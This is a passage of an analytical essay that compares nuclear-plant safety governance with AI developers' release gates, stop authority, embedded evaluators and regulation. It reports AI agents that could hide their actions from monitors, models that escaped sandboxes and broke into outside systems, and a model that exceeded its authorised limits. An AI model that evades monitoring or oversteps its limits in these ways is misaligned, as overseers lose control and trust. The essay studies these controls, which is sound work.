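The main weakness is that temporary measures tend to last. American plants have sometimes relied on fire watches for years instead of repairing fire barriers. Because a patrol costs little each day and the repair is a large one-time expense, it is easy to keep postponing the repair. An expiry date prevents this only if missing it has consequences the plant wants to avoid.

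### An exception record for a launch in ten days

Suppose a developer's framework requires 600 hours of red-teaming by outside biologists before any release. Training overran, so ten days before the launch the biologists have done only 360 hours. Together they can do 12 hours a day, so they will have done 480 hours by launch day and would need another ten days to finish.

The launch manager asks for an exception. The completed record might look like this:

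| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 600 hours of biological red-teaming on the final model before release |
| Shortfall | 120 hours on launch day |
| Cause | Training finished ten days late and the launch date did not move |
| Request | Access for 5,000 vetted business customers on the planned date, with no public release |
| Alternatives | Wait ten days, or offer these customers the previous model |
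| Estimated effect | Share of dangerous flaws missed rises from about 5 to 9 per cent |
| Compensating measures | A block on advanced biology questions, human review of flagged conversations, no fine-tuning by customers |
| Other exceptions for this launch | None |
| Findings so far | No serious problem still open |
| Expiry | 14 days after launch, when customers' access ends automatically |

The estimated effect is based on the constant-rate model of testing, with an average of 200 hours to find a flaw. The reviewer should ask how much the estimate depends on that average. If the worst flaws take an average of 600 hours to find, the full test would miss 37 per cent of them and the shortened test 45 per cent. The exception would then make a smaller relative difference, but only because the full test was already poor at finding these flaws, which is a good reason to reconsider the requirement.

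The launch manager may request the exception but may not sign it. The head of evaluations uses automatic logs to confirm the hours and findings. An independent reviewer, whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch, then decides whether the compensating measures are good enough. If the reviewer agrees, an executive with no responsibility for the product signs the exception and becomes accountable for the risk. The chief executive can refuse the exception but cannot grant it over the reviewer's objection. Only the board's safety committee can do that, after hearing from the reviewer directly, and it must record its reasons in writing.

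No one should be able to grant an exception when the biologists have already found a serious problem that engineers have not fixed, because the remaining hours are no longer the issue. A second exception for the same launch should also be very hard to get, because pressure from one deadline can lead people to waive several safeguards at once, and two exceptions that each look modest can add up to a large risk.

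If nobody has signed the request three days before the launch, the request lapses and the launch date moves. A signed exception lasts 14 days, which gives the biologists ten days to finish and the engineers four to fix and retest. It ends immediately if the block on biology questions fails. The release software should enforce these rules by refusing to serve the model without a valid record, since xAI's experience with Grok suggests that a review is easy to skip when the software doesn't require it. Nobody can renew the exception, so a manager who wants more time has to submit a new request and explain why the first estimate was wrong.

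To lift the hold on a public release, the company would need logs showing 600 hours of work on the exact version it plans to release, a successful retest of every serious finding, and the reviewer's signature. Neither a rival's launch nor two weeks without incident among the first customers would count. Those customers are five thousand vetted businesses, which are unlikely to include anyone trying to make a weapon, so their good behaviour is almost no evidence about the danger the test was meant to detect.

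Filling in the record may persuade a manager to wait. The exception gains ten days of sales to a limited group of customers, but it means a weaker test, extra staff to review conversations and the risk of cutting those customers off a fortnight later. Skipping the last 120 hours is much easier when nobody has to write down what the company gains by doing so.

### Independent assurance

American nuclear rules require the people who check quality to have enough authority, and enough independence from cost and schedule, to raise problems and see them fixed. A British nuclear site must have a nuclear safety committee that includes some members who are independent of the site's operations. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation and give reasons.

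This kind of committee addresses overruled findings, such as the reported conclusion that Google's Bard was not ready. With one in place, the decision-makers would have received that conclusion in the reviewers' own words, and launching anyway would have required a written answer.

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety Advisory Group. In the first version of the framework, the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms and could override their advice, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, while the board could overrule the chief executive. In the current version, OpenAI's leadership still makes the final decision, with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI made this committee an independent part of the board, it gave it the power to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt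 toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

The board committee therefore has more formal power than a British nuclear safety committee, which can't delay anything. But it needs good information to use its veto well, and OpenAI's directors have been badly informed before. Altman reportedly did not tell them about Microsoft's test in India. The committee should receive the Safety Advisory Group's advice directly from the group, before leadership decides.

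The advisory group is less independent because its members help to lead the company and may own shares in it. A reviewer who reports to the board and gets no launch bonus can still lose a great deal of money if a launch is delayed before a share sale. Few reviewers at a nuclear plant have so much of their own wealth at stake. A developer could pay its reviewers in cash, or it could stop them from selling shares for several years after they approve a model so that an accident would cost them more than a delay.

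Expertise is a harder problem because, as Barkett and colleagues point out, the knowledge needed to judge the most advanced models comes from building them, so it collects in the companies that build them. They use the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, to show how far overseers can come to depend on the company they oversee. Boeing's own employees carried out much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration, and managers at the agency overruled its engineers when they raised concerns. An AI developer can reduce the problem by moving experienced researchers into assurance for a few years, but they will be reviewing former colleagues and may want their old jobs back. OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

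A company could publish how often its reviewers reject requests, which would give outsiders some idea of whether the reviewers affect its decisions. If an advisory group has approved all 40 requests it received, it is more likely that staff have learned it will agree than that they bring it only excellent proposals.

### Stop authority

A reactor operator who judges that safety is in jeopardy can shut the reactor down without proof or anyone's permission. Restarting takes much longer, because several people first have to establish why it stopped.

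OpenAI has built something like a nuclear reactor operator's shutdown button. Its "Control Room" can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own. This is a sensible design because the team with the tightest deadline is the most likely to postpone building one.

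Who may give the command to stop a model matters more than how fast the command runs. If an engineer has to wake a vice-president for approval, stopping the model may take three hours, even if the command itself takes 35 seconds. Formal authority to stop may not be enough either, as the Watts Bar operators found even though the rule was to stop when unsure.

A company can find out whether staff trust their authority to stop a run by looking at mistaken stops. If nobody has ever stopped a run that turned out to be fine, staff are probably waiting until they are certain something is wrong. If each mistaken stop wastes two hours of computing and there are 20 a year, the company loses 40 hours, far less than any of the pauses OpenAI made in 2026. When someone makes a mistaken stop, managers should thank them in front of other staff.

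After a serious alert, the decision to restart a model should also belong to someone other than its user, because the user wants the work finished. IT Brief New Zealand described controls that OpenAI introduced when it returned a model to internal use after a pause. A monitor could interrupt a long session, and the user could then review the case and decide whether the model should continue. Leaving that decision to the user may be fine for minor alerts.

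People can stop a danger only if they can see it. HSE describes a tunnel that collapsed after the company relied on one experienced person to recognise danger but gave that person no reliable instruments to show when the ground was becoming unstable. An engineer in charge of several hundred agents has the same difficulty recognising danger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

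### OpenAI's reviews before each stage

In its account of 18 November 2026, OpenAI calls for safety cases, a review before a model moves to each new stage, and roles for the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. It expects the process to slow its releases, IT Home reported.

Reviewing a model before each stage is a clear improvement on approving it just before the public launch. Once OpenAI's staff begin using a model internally, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's messages and code. The model can then do serious damage, even if the company later decides not to release it.

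The safety cases are less mature than the name suggests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says the company should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power when each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. This is a fair description of the problem, because OpenAI's researchers can't predict what a model halfway through training will do next year in the way that a reactor's designers usually can for a reactor.

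A safety case also needs a rule for what happens if it is incomplete when the next stage is due to start. If the rule is that the next stage cannot start until the safety case is complete, the review works like a nuclear operating limit. If leaders can decide each time how much of a safety case is enough, the review gives them better information but leaves them just as free to proceed.

Outsiders can compare what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Such a comparison can show whether a framework has an exception procedure, but not whether people use it shortly before a launch.

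### What stopped work in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed important work in 2026, so we can ask whether their existing rules led them to do so or whether something had to go wrong first.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* attributes OpenAI's August stop to both the finding that Astra might be Critical and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The framework's existing rule on Critical models could explain a hold on Astra, but the two-week pause covered models intended for release more generally, so the break-in is the more likely reason for that pause.

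Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that when OpenAI restarted the work, it assessed workloads one at a time and kept many paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. A single restart date would have been easier to announce, but it would have created another deadline.

On 20 September a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It announced this on 25 September. The public had not known about the incident, so OpenAI seems to have acted on its own alarm rather than on outside complaints, which is better than its response to the employees' emails earlier in the year. The summer's publicity had presumably made executives quicker to act. According to Qianlong, a Beijing news site,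 OpenAI also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the affected one. ChatGPT stayed available throughout, so the pause delayed OpenAI's development work but did not interrupt its sales.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October. The test was much better evidence than a promise to be careful, because the environments could fail it and initially did. However, OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, so outsiders could not question the evidence beforehand. METR and Redwood Research had also reported weaknesses from an earlier review but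 had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the case that most resembles a release gate working normally. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. But the decision became public three days after OpenAI announced the September pause, when launching a model with this fault would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it had less to lose by waiting.

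Anthropic first paused work after incidents involving its own models. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems. Qianlong reports that Anthropic responded by freezing some reinforcement learning environments, pausing non-essential training and moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work.

The company's later delay is harder to classify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and no incident had caused it. Anthropic waited because it had decided to require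 better security and alignment than it had at the time. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A standard stopped the work, but Anthropic adopted that standard at about the same time as it decided on the delay. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to wait that autumn, but not that a rule would have made them wait if they had been unwilling. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot tell when the work is good enough to resume. It also notes that Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq 11 days before the announcement and kept releasing products on schedule. The post accepts that Anthropic probably postponed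 something, because the company had reportedly mentioned the delay in its filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

| Stop | Relevant rule already in force | Incident | Grounds for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Safeguards during development for Critical models | Break-in at Hugging Face | Assessment of each workload |
| OpenAI, September | Monitoring that raised the alarm | A model reached an outside chatbot | Attempted escapes by AI agents, then fixes |
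| GPT-6.1 Astra | Testing before release | None known for this model, but two recent ones at OpenAI | Unclear |
| Anthropic's training environments | None known | Break-ins by Claude models | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pre-training | None, as the new standard came with the delay | None, according to Amodei | Anthropic's own judgement |

None of the five cases is a clear example of an existing rule stopping important work while everything seemed to be going well. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest. Rules may stop work more often than these cases suggest, because ordinary stops get little attention. For example, a good rule should delay a launch from Tuesday to Friday if someone needs that time to finish a test. Companies could make such delays visible by publishing how many launches their release gates delayed, and for how long.

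OpenAI has also complained that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to InfoCom, a Greek trade publication. The complaint is self-interested but reasonable. A nuclear plant manager who shuts down on the third day knows that a rival with a broken generator faces similar limits.

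### The case against more rules

Barkett and colleagues doubt that additional rules will help much on their own, because they think organisations drift into danger mostly while following rules. In all three disasters they studied, people raised concerns and managers overruled them, and both followed proper procedure. A developer could adopt every control described above and still drift in the same way.

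This is a serious objection to exception records in particular. The first exception might take two days of argument. By the tenth, staff would have a template with the compensating measures filled in, and the reviewer would remember that the previous nine had caused no trouble. The procedure would then produce the complacency it was meant to prevent. A company can resist this by capping exceptions. For example, after three exceptions to the same requirement in a year, it would have to give the test enough time or rewrite the requirement openly. Barkett and colleagues advise treating earlier successful launches as "precedent rather than proof". By the same reasoning, the reviewer should not accept nine harmless exceptions as a reason for the tenth.

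But their own recommendations are largely rules. They want safety staff to report outside the chain of command responsible for the launch, with a power to halt deployment that managers under pressure to ship cannot override. They want companies to record safety objections and answer them in writing. They also recommend pre-mortems, in which staff imagine before a launch that it has gone badly and work out which decisions could have caused the failure. A new rule is unlikely to help if it only adds another approval by the same executives, but it has a better chance if it moves a decision to someone else or makes the work stop by default.

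Automatic limits are probably harder to erode than judgements, because people have less room to argue about whether a monitor has been off for 30 minutes than about whether a risk is acceptable. They can still erode, because staff who find 30 minutes inconvenient will ask for 60, and may have a good argument each time. Little direct evidence shows which controls resist drift best, since the disasters that researchers study happened in organisations that had plenty of controls.

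Each new control also takes time that the schedule may not allow, so it is worth looking for unnecessary rules, as HSE advises, before adopting any of the other measures.

However well internal controls are designed, a chief executive who cannot overrule the reviewer may still be able to replace the reviewer, cut the assurance team's budget or persuade the board to change the procedure before the next launch.

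## Enforcement and hold points outside the company

A chief executive can replace an awkward reviewer but not the regulator. Nuclear operators answer to several outsiders they did not choose, some of whom can keep a plant shut for as long as they have doubts. By the end of 2026, AI developers were subject to weaker versions of most of these controls, very few of which could delay a launch.

### A regulator's consent

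A hold point is a stage that work may not pass until someone outside the production line consents. British reactors shut down periodically for inspection, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can require the operator to get its consent before restarting a reactor, which earns no revenue while it is shut down.

The wait for a regulator's permission can be long. In March 2018, EDF shut down a reactor at its Hunterston B power station in Scotland and found about 370 cracks in the graphite core, more than the agreed limit of 350. EDF argued that the reactor could run safely with more cracks, and prepared a new safety case. The regulator, ONR, let it restart in August 2020, for about six months of operation. EDF got its limit relaxed, much as Anthropic and OpenAI have relaxed some of their own rules, but the reactor stayed shut until EDF had persuaded engineers who gained nothing from selling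 the electricity.

No company needs a regulator's consent to release an AI model in the United States or the European Union. The European Commission comes closest to being able to block a release. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, where necessary, require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a company can launch a model once it has sent the Commission its safety report, without waiting for an answer. The Commission's powers also concern the European market, so they do little about a model that a company is still testing in-house, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

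### State laws and federal drafts

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a developer's heaviest duties begin. It gives nobody the power to block a launch. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious incidents. The bill that New York's legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped the ban.

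California passed laws on AI audits in 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits improve on disclosure because someone outside the company checks whether its account is true. An auditor could have examined whether OpenAI followed its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, instead of leaving the company and its critics to argue about it. However, a yearly audit would cover several launches after they had happened. Anthropic supported the disclosure laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

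Several federal proposals go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic has pitched its own bill to Congress, and Politico obtained a copy. According to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

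Anthropic's draft would require government officials to show that a model was dangerous, whereas at a nuclear hold point the operator has to show that restarting is safe. Officials who merely doubted that ten days of testing was enough would probably have to let the launch go ahead.

A federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, one of the bill's sponsors wrote in a published summary that more protective state laws would survive.

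### Inspectors at the site

American nuclear plants must give the NRC's resident inspectors office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC moves its inspectors to other sites every few years so they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

An inspector who can enter a control room at any hour sees how people work when they haven't prepared for a visit. But inspectors can still miss problems, as they did with the corroded reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

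AI companies have begun to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to this in September, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has gone further to date. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit,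 needs approval to publish.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

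On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused.

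This condition matters a great deal for production pressure because much of the evidence comes from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a test short to meet a launch date, the logs may show that the test was cut short but not why. Unless OpenAI confirmed this embarrassing account of its own manager, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people could still follow one launch closely, which might reveal more about deadlines than a shallow review of everything. But they have no power to stop the launch, and the company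 chose them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Penalties for individuals

When a regulator fines a company, the shareholders pay, and the manager responsible may keep their bonus. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.5, addresses this by holding individuals liable. It forbids anyone who works for a reactor operator or its contractors from deliberately putting the operator in breach of NRC rules or its licence, even if someone catches the problem in time. It also forbids them from knowingly giving false information that matters to the NRC. The NRC can ban offenders from nuclear work for years. The rule doesn't cover honest mistakes, so people can admit them without risking a ban.

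In 2006 the NRC used the rule to ban David Geisen, a former engineering manager at the Davis-Besse plant, for five years over misleading statements about past inspections of the reactor's lid. A jury convicted him in 2007 of concealing information and making false statements. In 2009 an NRC licensing board overturned the ban because it was not persuaded that he had known the statements were false. FirstEnergy paid $28 million under an agreement that spared it from prosecution.

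Proving what a person knew is difficult, and the rule is easier to enforce against the engineer who signed a false record than against the executive who set an impossible deadline. The rule is still useful before anything goes wrong. If a manager asks an engineer to sign for a test that nobody ran, the engineer can answer, "I could lose my career over this." Many people would find it easier to say this than to call the manager reckless.

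The main AI laws have no equivalent. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act penalize companies rather than individuals for safety failures. Individuals can be liable under general laws. Lying to federal investigators is a crime whether the subject is AI or reactors, and Anthropic's executives could face personal liability for misleading investors now that its shares are listed. But a false entry in an internal test record may deceive only colleagues, and no one can lie to an investigator about it until an investigator asks.

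Legislators could adopt a misconduct rule for AI without agreeing on how dangerous the models are. Enforcing it would require only a clear record of the tests the company had promised and evidence that someone had knowingly falsified the results. The rule would do nothing about a company that openly promised very little testing.

### Review by competitors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, evaluate each plant about every two years and give it an unpublished rating. Executives learn how they compare with their peers, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. People who run reactors can recognise a shortcut that an official might miss, and they can criticise poor practice even if it breaks no rule.

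Peer pressure worked poorly at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania until the regulator acted. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years, but large changes came after the NRC shut the plant in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then put its criticisms to the owner's board, and the chief executive soon left.

AI developers have no comparable institute. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's models and published the results, but neither inspected how the other decides to launch. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is not legally enforceable. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases before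 anyone uses a new model. Such an agreement would be much closer to nuclear peer review.

It would also be harder to arrange among AI developers. Two nuclear plants 1,000 miles apart rarely compete for the same customer, and both suffer if either has an accident. AI developers also suffer from one another's accidents, as the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in showed, but a visiting expert from OpenAI could learn things at Anthropic that are worth billions of dollars. Non-profits such as METR can do some of this work with less risk to trade secrets, although they lack experience of launching a product against a deadline.

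| AI control | What it requires | Can it stop a release? | Does it penalise individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Risk assessment, protections and reports | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model in the EU, but its consent is not needed first | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework, compliance with it, and incident reports | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar disclosure, with faster incident reports | No | No |
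| State audits, including Illinois's from 2028 | An outside check on the company | Not through the audit itself | Not through the audit itself |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors, voluntarily | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Access, with limits on what they publish | No | No |

### Would common limits remove the pressure?

A company that delays a model for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose a 60-day delay costs a developer $600 million if its rivals launch in the meantime, but only $100 million if they all wait. If the developer expects the delay to prevent $300 million in losses from accidents and lawsuits, it will wait under a limit that also applies to its rivals, but not alone. Each company would still profit by secretly launching early while the others waited, so the limit would need enforcement.

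Amodei's essays and OpenAI's recent proposals rely on this kind of argument. In September, OpenAI asked governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop. In his first essay, Amodei called for companies and democratic governments to agree on limits. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one possible version, in which a model that reached a certain capability could not advance or be deployed without evidence of specific safety properties. That would be a hold point if someone outside the company judged the evidence. Amodei also noted that governments might have to exempt such cooperation from competition law, which normally stops rivals from agreeing to delay their products.

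His second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

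The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. If a company produced such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep it out of capability research for about 12 per cent of that time, and a 60-day wait for half of it. The proposal exempts safety work, but much research on controlling models also makes them more useful, so a team in a hurry will have good reason to call its project safety work.

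OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) explains that developers would agree not to cross certain limits until they could monitor and understand their models better. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came i-th, then over N tokens

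perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance, and 4 if it always gives it a one-in-four chance, so lower is better. Developers can measure perplexity during training, before anyone uses the model. They would have to agree on the test text and on how to divide it into tokens, since both affect the score. Reinforcement learning or better tools can also make a model much better at long tasks without improving its text prediction, and a limit on perplexity alone would not cover these gains.

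OpenAI adopted the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people and proof of adequate safeguards before a developer crosses each threshold. The company argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and suggested using other evaluations alongside perplexity. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, and Amodei gave no values for his capability thresholds, so nobody can yet tell which model any of these proposals would have delayed.

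The nuclear record suggests that common limits would remove only part of the pressure. American reactors have shared limits for decades, but FirstEnergy resisted an early shutdown. The Tennessee Valley Authority is owned by the government and faces little competition for customers, yet its outage managers pushed the Watts Bar operators to stay on schedule. An idle reactor loses money whatever neighbouring plants do, and an AI developer with investors and expensive computers is in a similar position.

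A common limit would also raise the stakes of the tests that enforce it. If a model just above the threshold must wait three months and one just below can launch right away, the people testing a model near the threshold will be under great pressure to find that it falls below, so they should not work for the company that built it.

### Rivals, Washington and other objections

Not every developer is slowing down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on a partisan site, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. That pace makes Anthropic's six-week delay look like a significant disadvantage in a race where, as Amodei observes, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It does not show that Google DeepMind tested any of the models badly, since related models can share much of their testing.

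OpenAI, too, kept launching models. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use on 17 November. It began offering a version of one of them in ChatGPT on 23 November, the day after Pachocki's essay. The proposal did not commit OpenAI to stop on its own, and a company that argues for common limits has a respectable reason to carry on until everyone else agrees.

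Donald Trump's administration opposes a slowdown. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's answer is tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which would give American companies more time to be careful. This is reasonable if the controls work, but it makes the plan's safety depend partly on preventing smuggling.

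The administration has opposed even disclosure requirements. Broadband Breakfast reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports, much like California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that federal legislation could advance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so a bill that Trump vetoes would need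 many Republican votes to become law.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers would end up writing rules that only they can afford to follow, and that nobody would supervise the officials with the power to switch AI off. The first worry is a good reason to exempt small companies, as Amodei proposes, and to be suspicious of any bill a developer drafts for itself.

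Others think the proposals are too weak. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports required risk reports and audits but doubts they would have much effect, because a company could probably game a risk report if it wanted to.

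### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The NRC can keep a plant shut without proving that an accident is imminent, because a company can't lawfully run a reactor without a licence. AI developers don't need an operating licence. The closest equivalent is access to the European market, but a company that loses it can keep training models elsewhere.

Nuclear regulators can also compare a plant with a limit that engineers worked out in advance, such as the maximum number of cracks in a graphite core. AI has no agreed safe limit. An official who blocks a model today would have to defend a judgement, probably against a company whose experts know the model far better. Procedural limits are easier to defend. If a company promised 600 hours of testing and ran 360, an official can establish that without knowing how many hours would make the model safe.

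Qualified inspectors are scarce. METR is one of the evaluators at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it also investigated the Hugging Face break-in. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024. A new AI agency could hire from the developers, but it would have to compete with their salaries, and its best inspectors might hope to return to the developers.

Even an experienced regulator with the power to withdraw a licence can give in to schedule pressure, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant run for six extra weeks. A Japanese parliamentary investigation blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. An AI regulator would face similar pressure from lobbying by companies that the White House sees as essential to competing with China.

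The regulator would have deadlines too. If an agency had 60 days and six people to review each model, its reviewers could end up as rushed as OpenAI's testers were with GPT-4o. The rule for what happens when the deadline passes would then matter more than the length of the review. A reactor that needs ONR's consent to restart stays shut while the review is unfinished. But under the bill Anthropic has pitched, a model could go ahead unless the government had shown it was dangerous.
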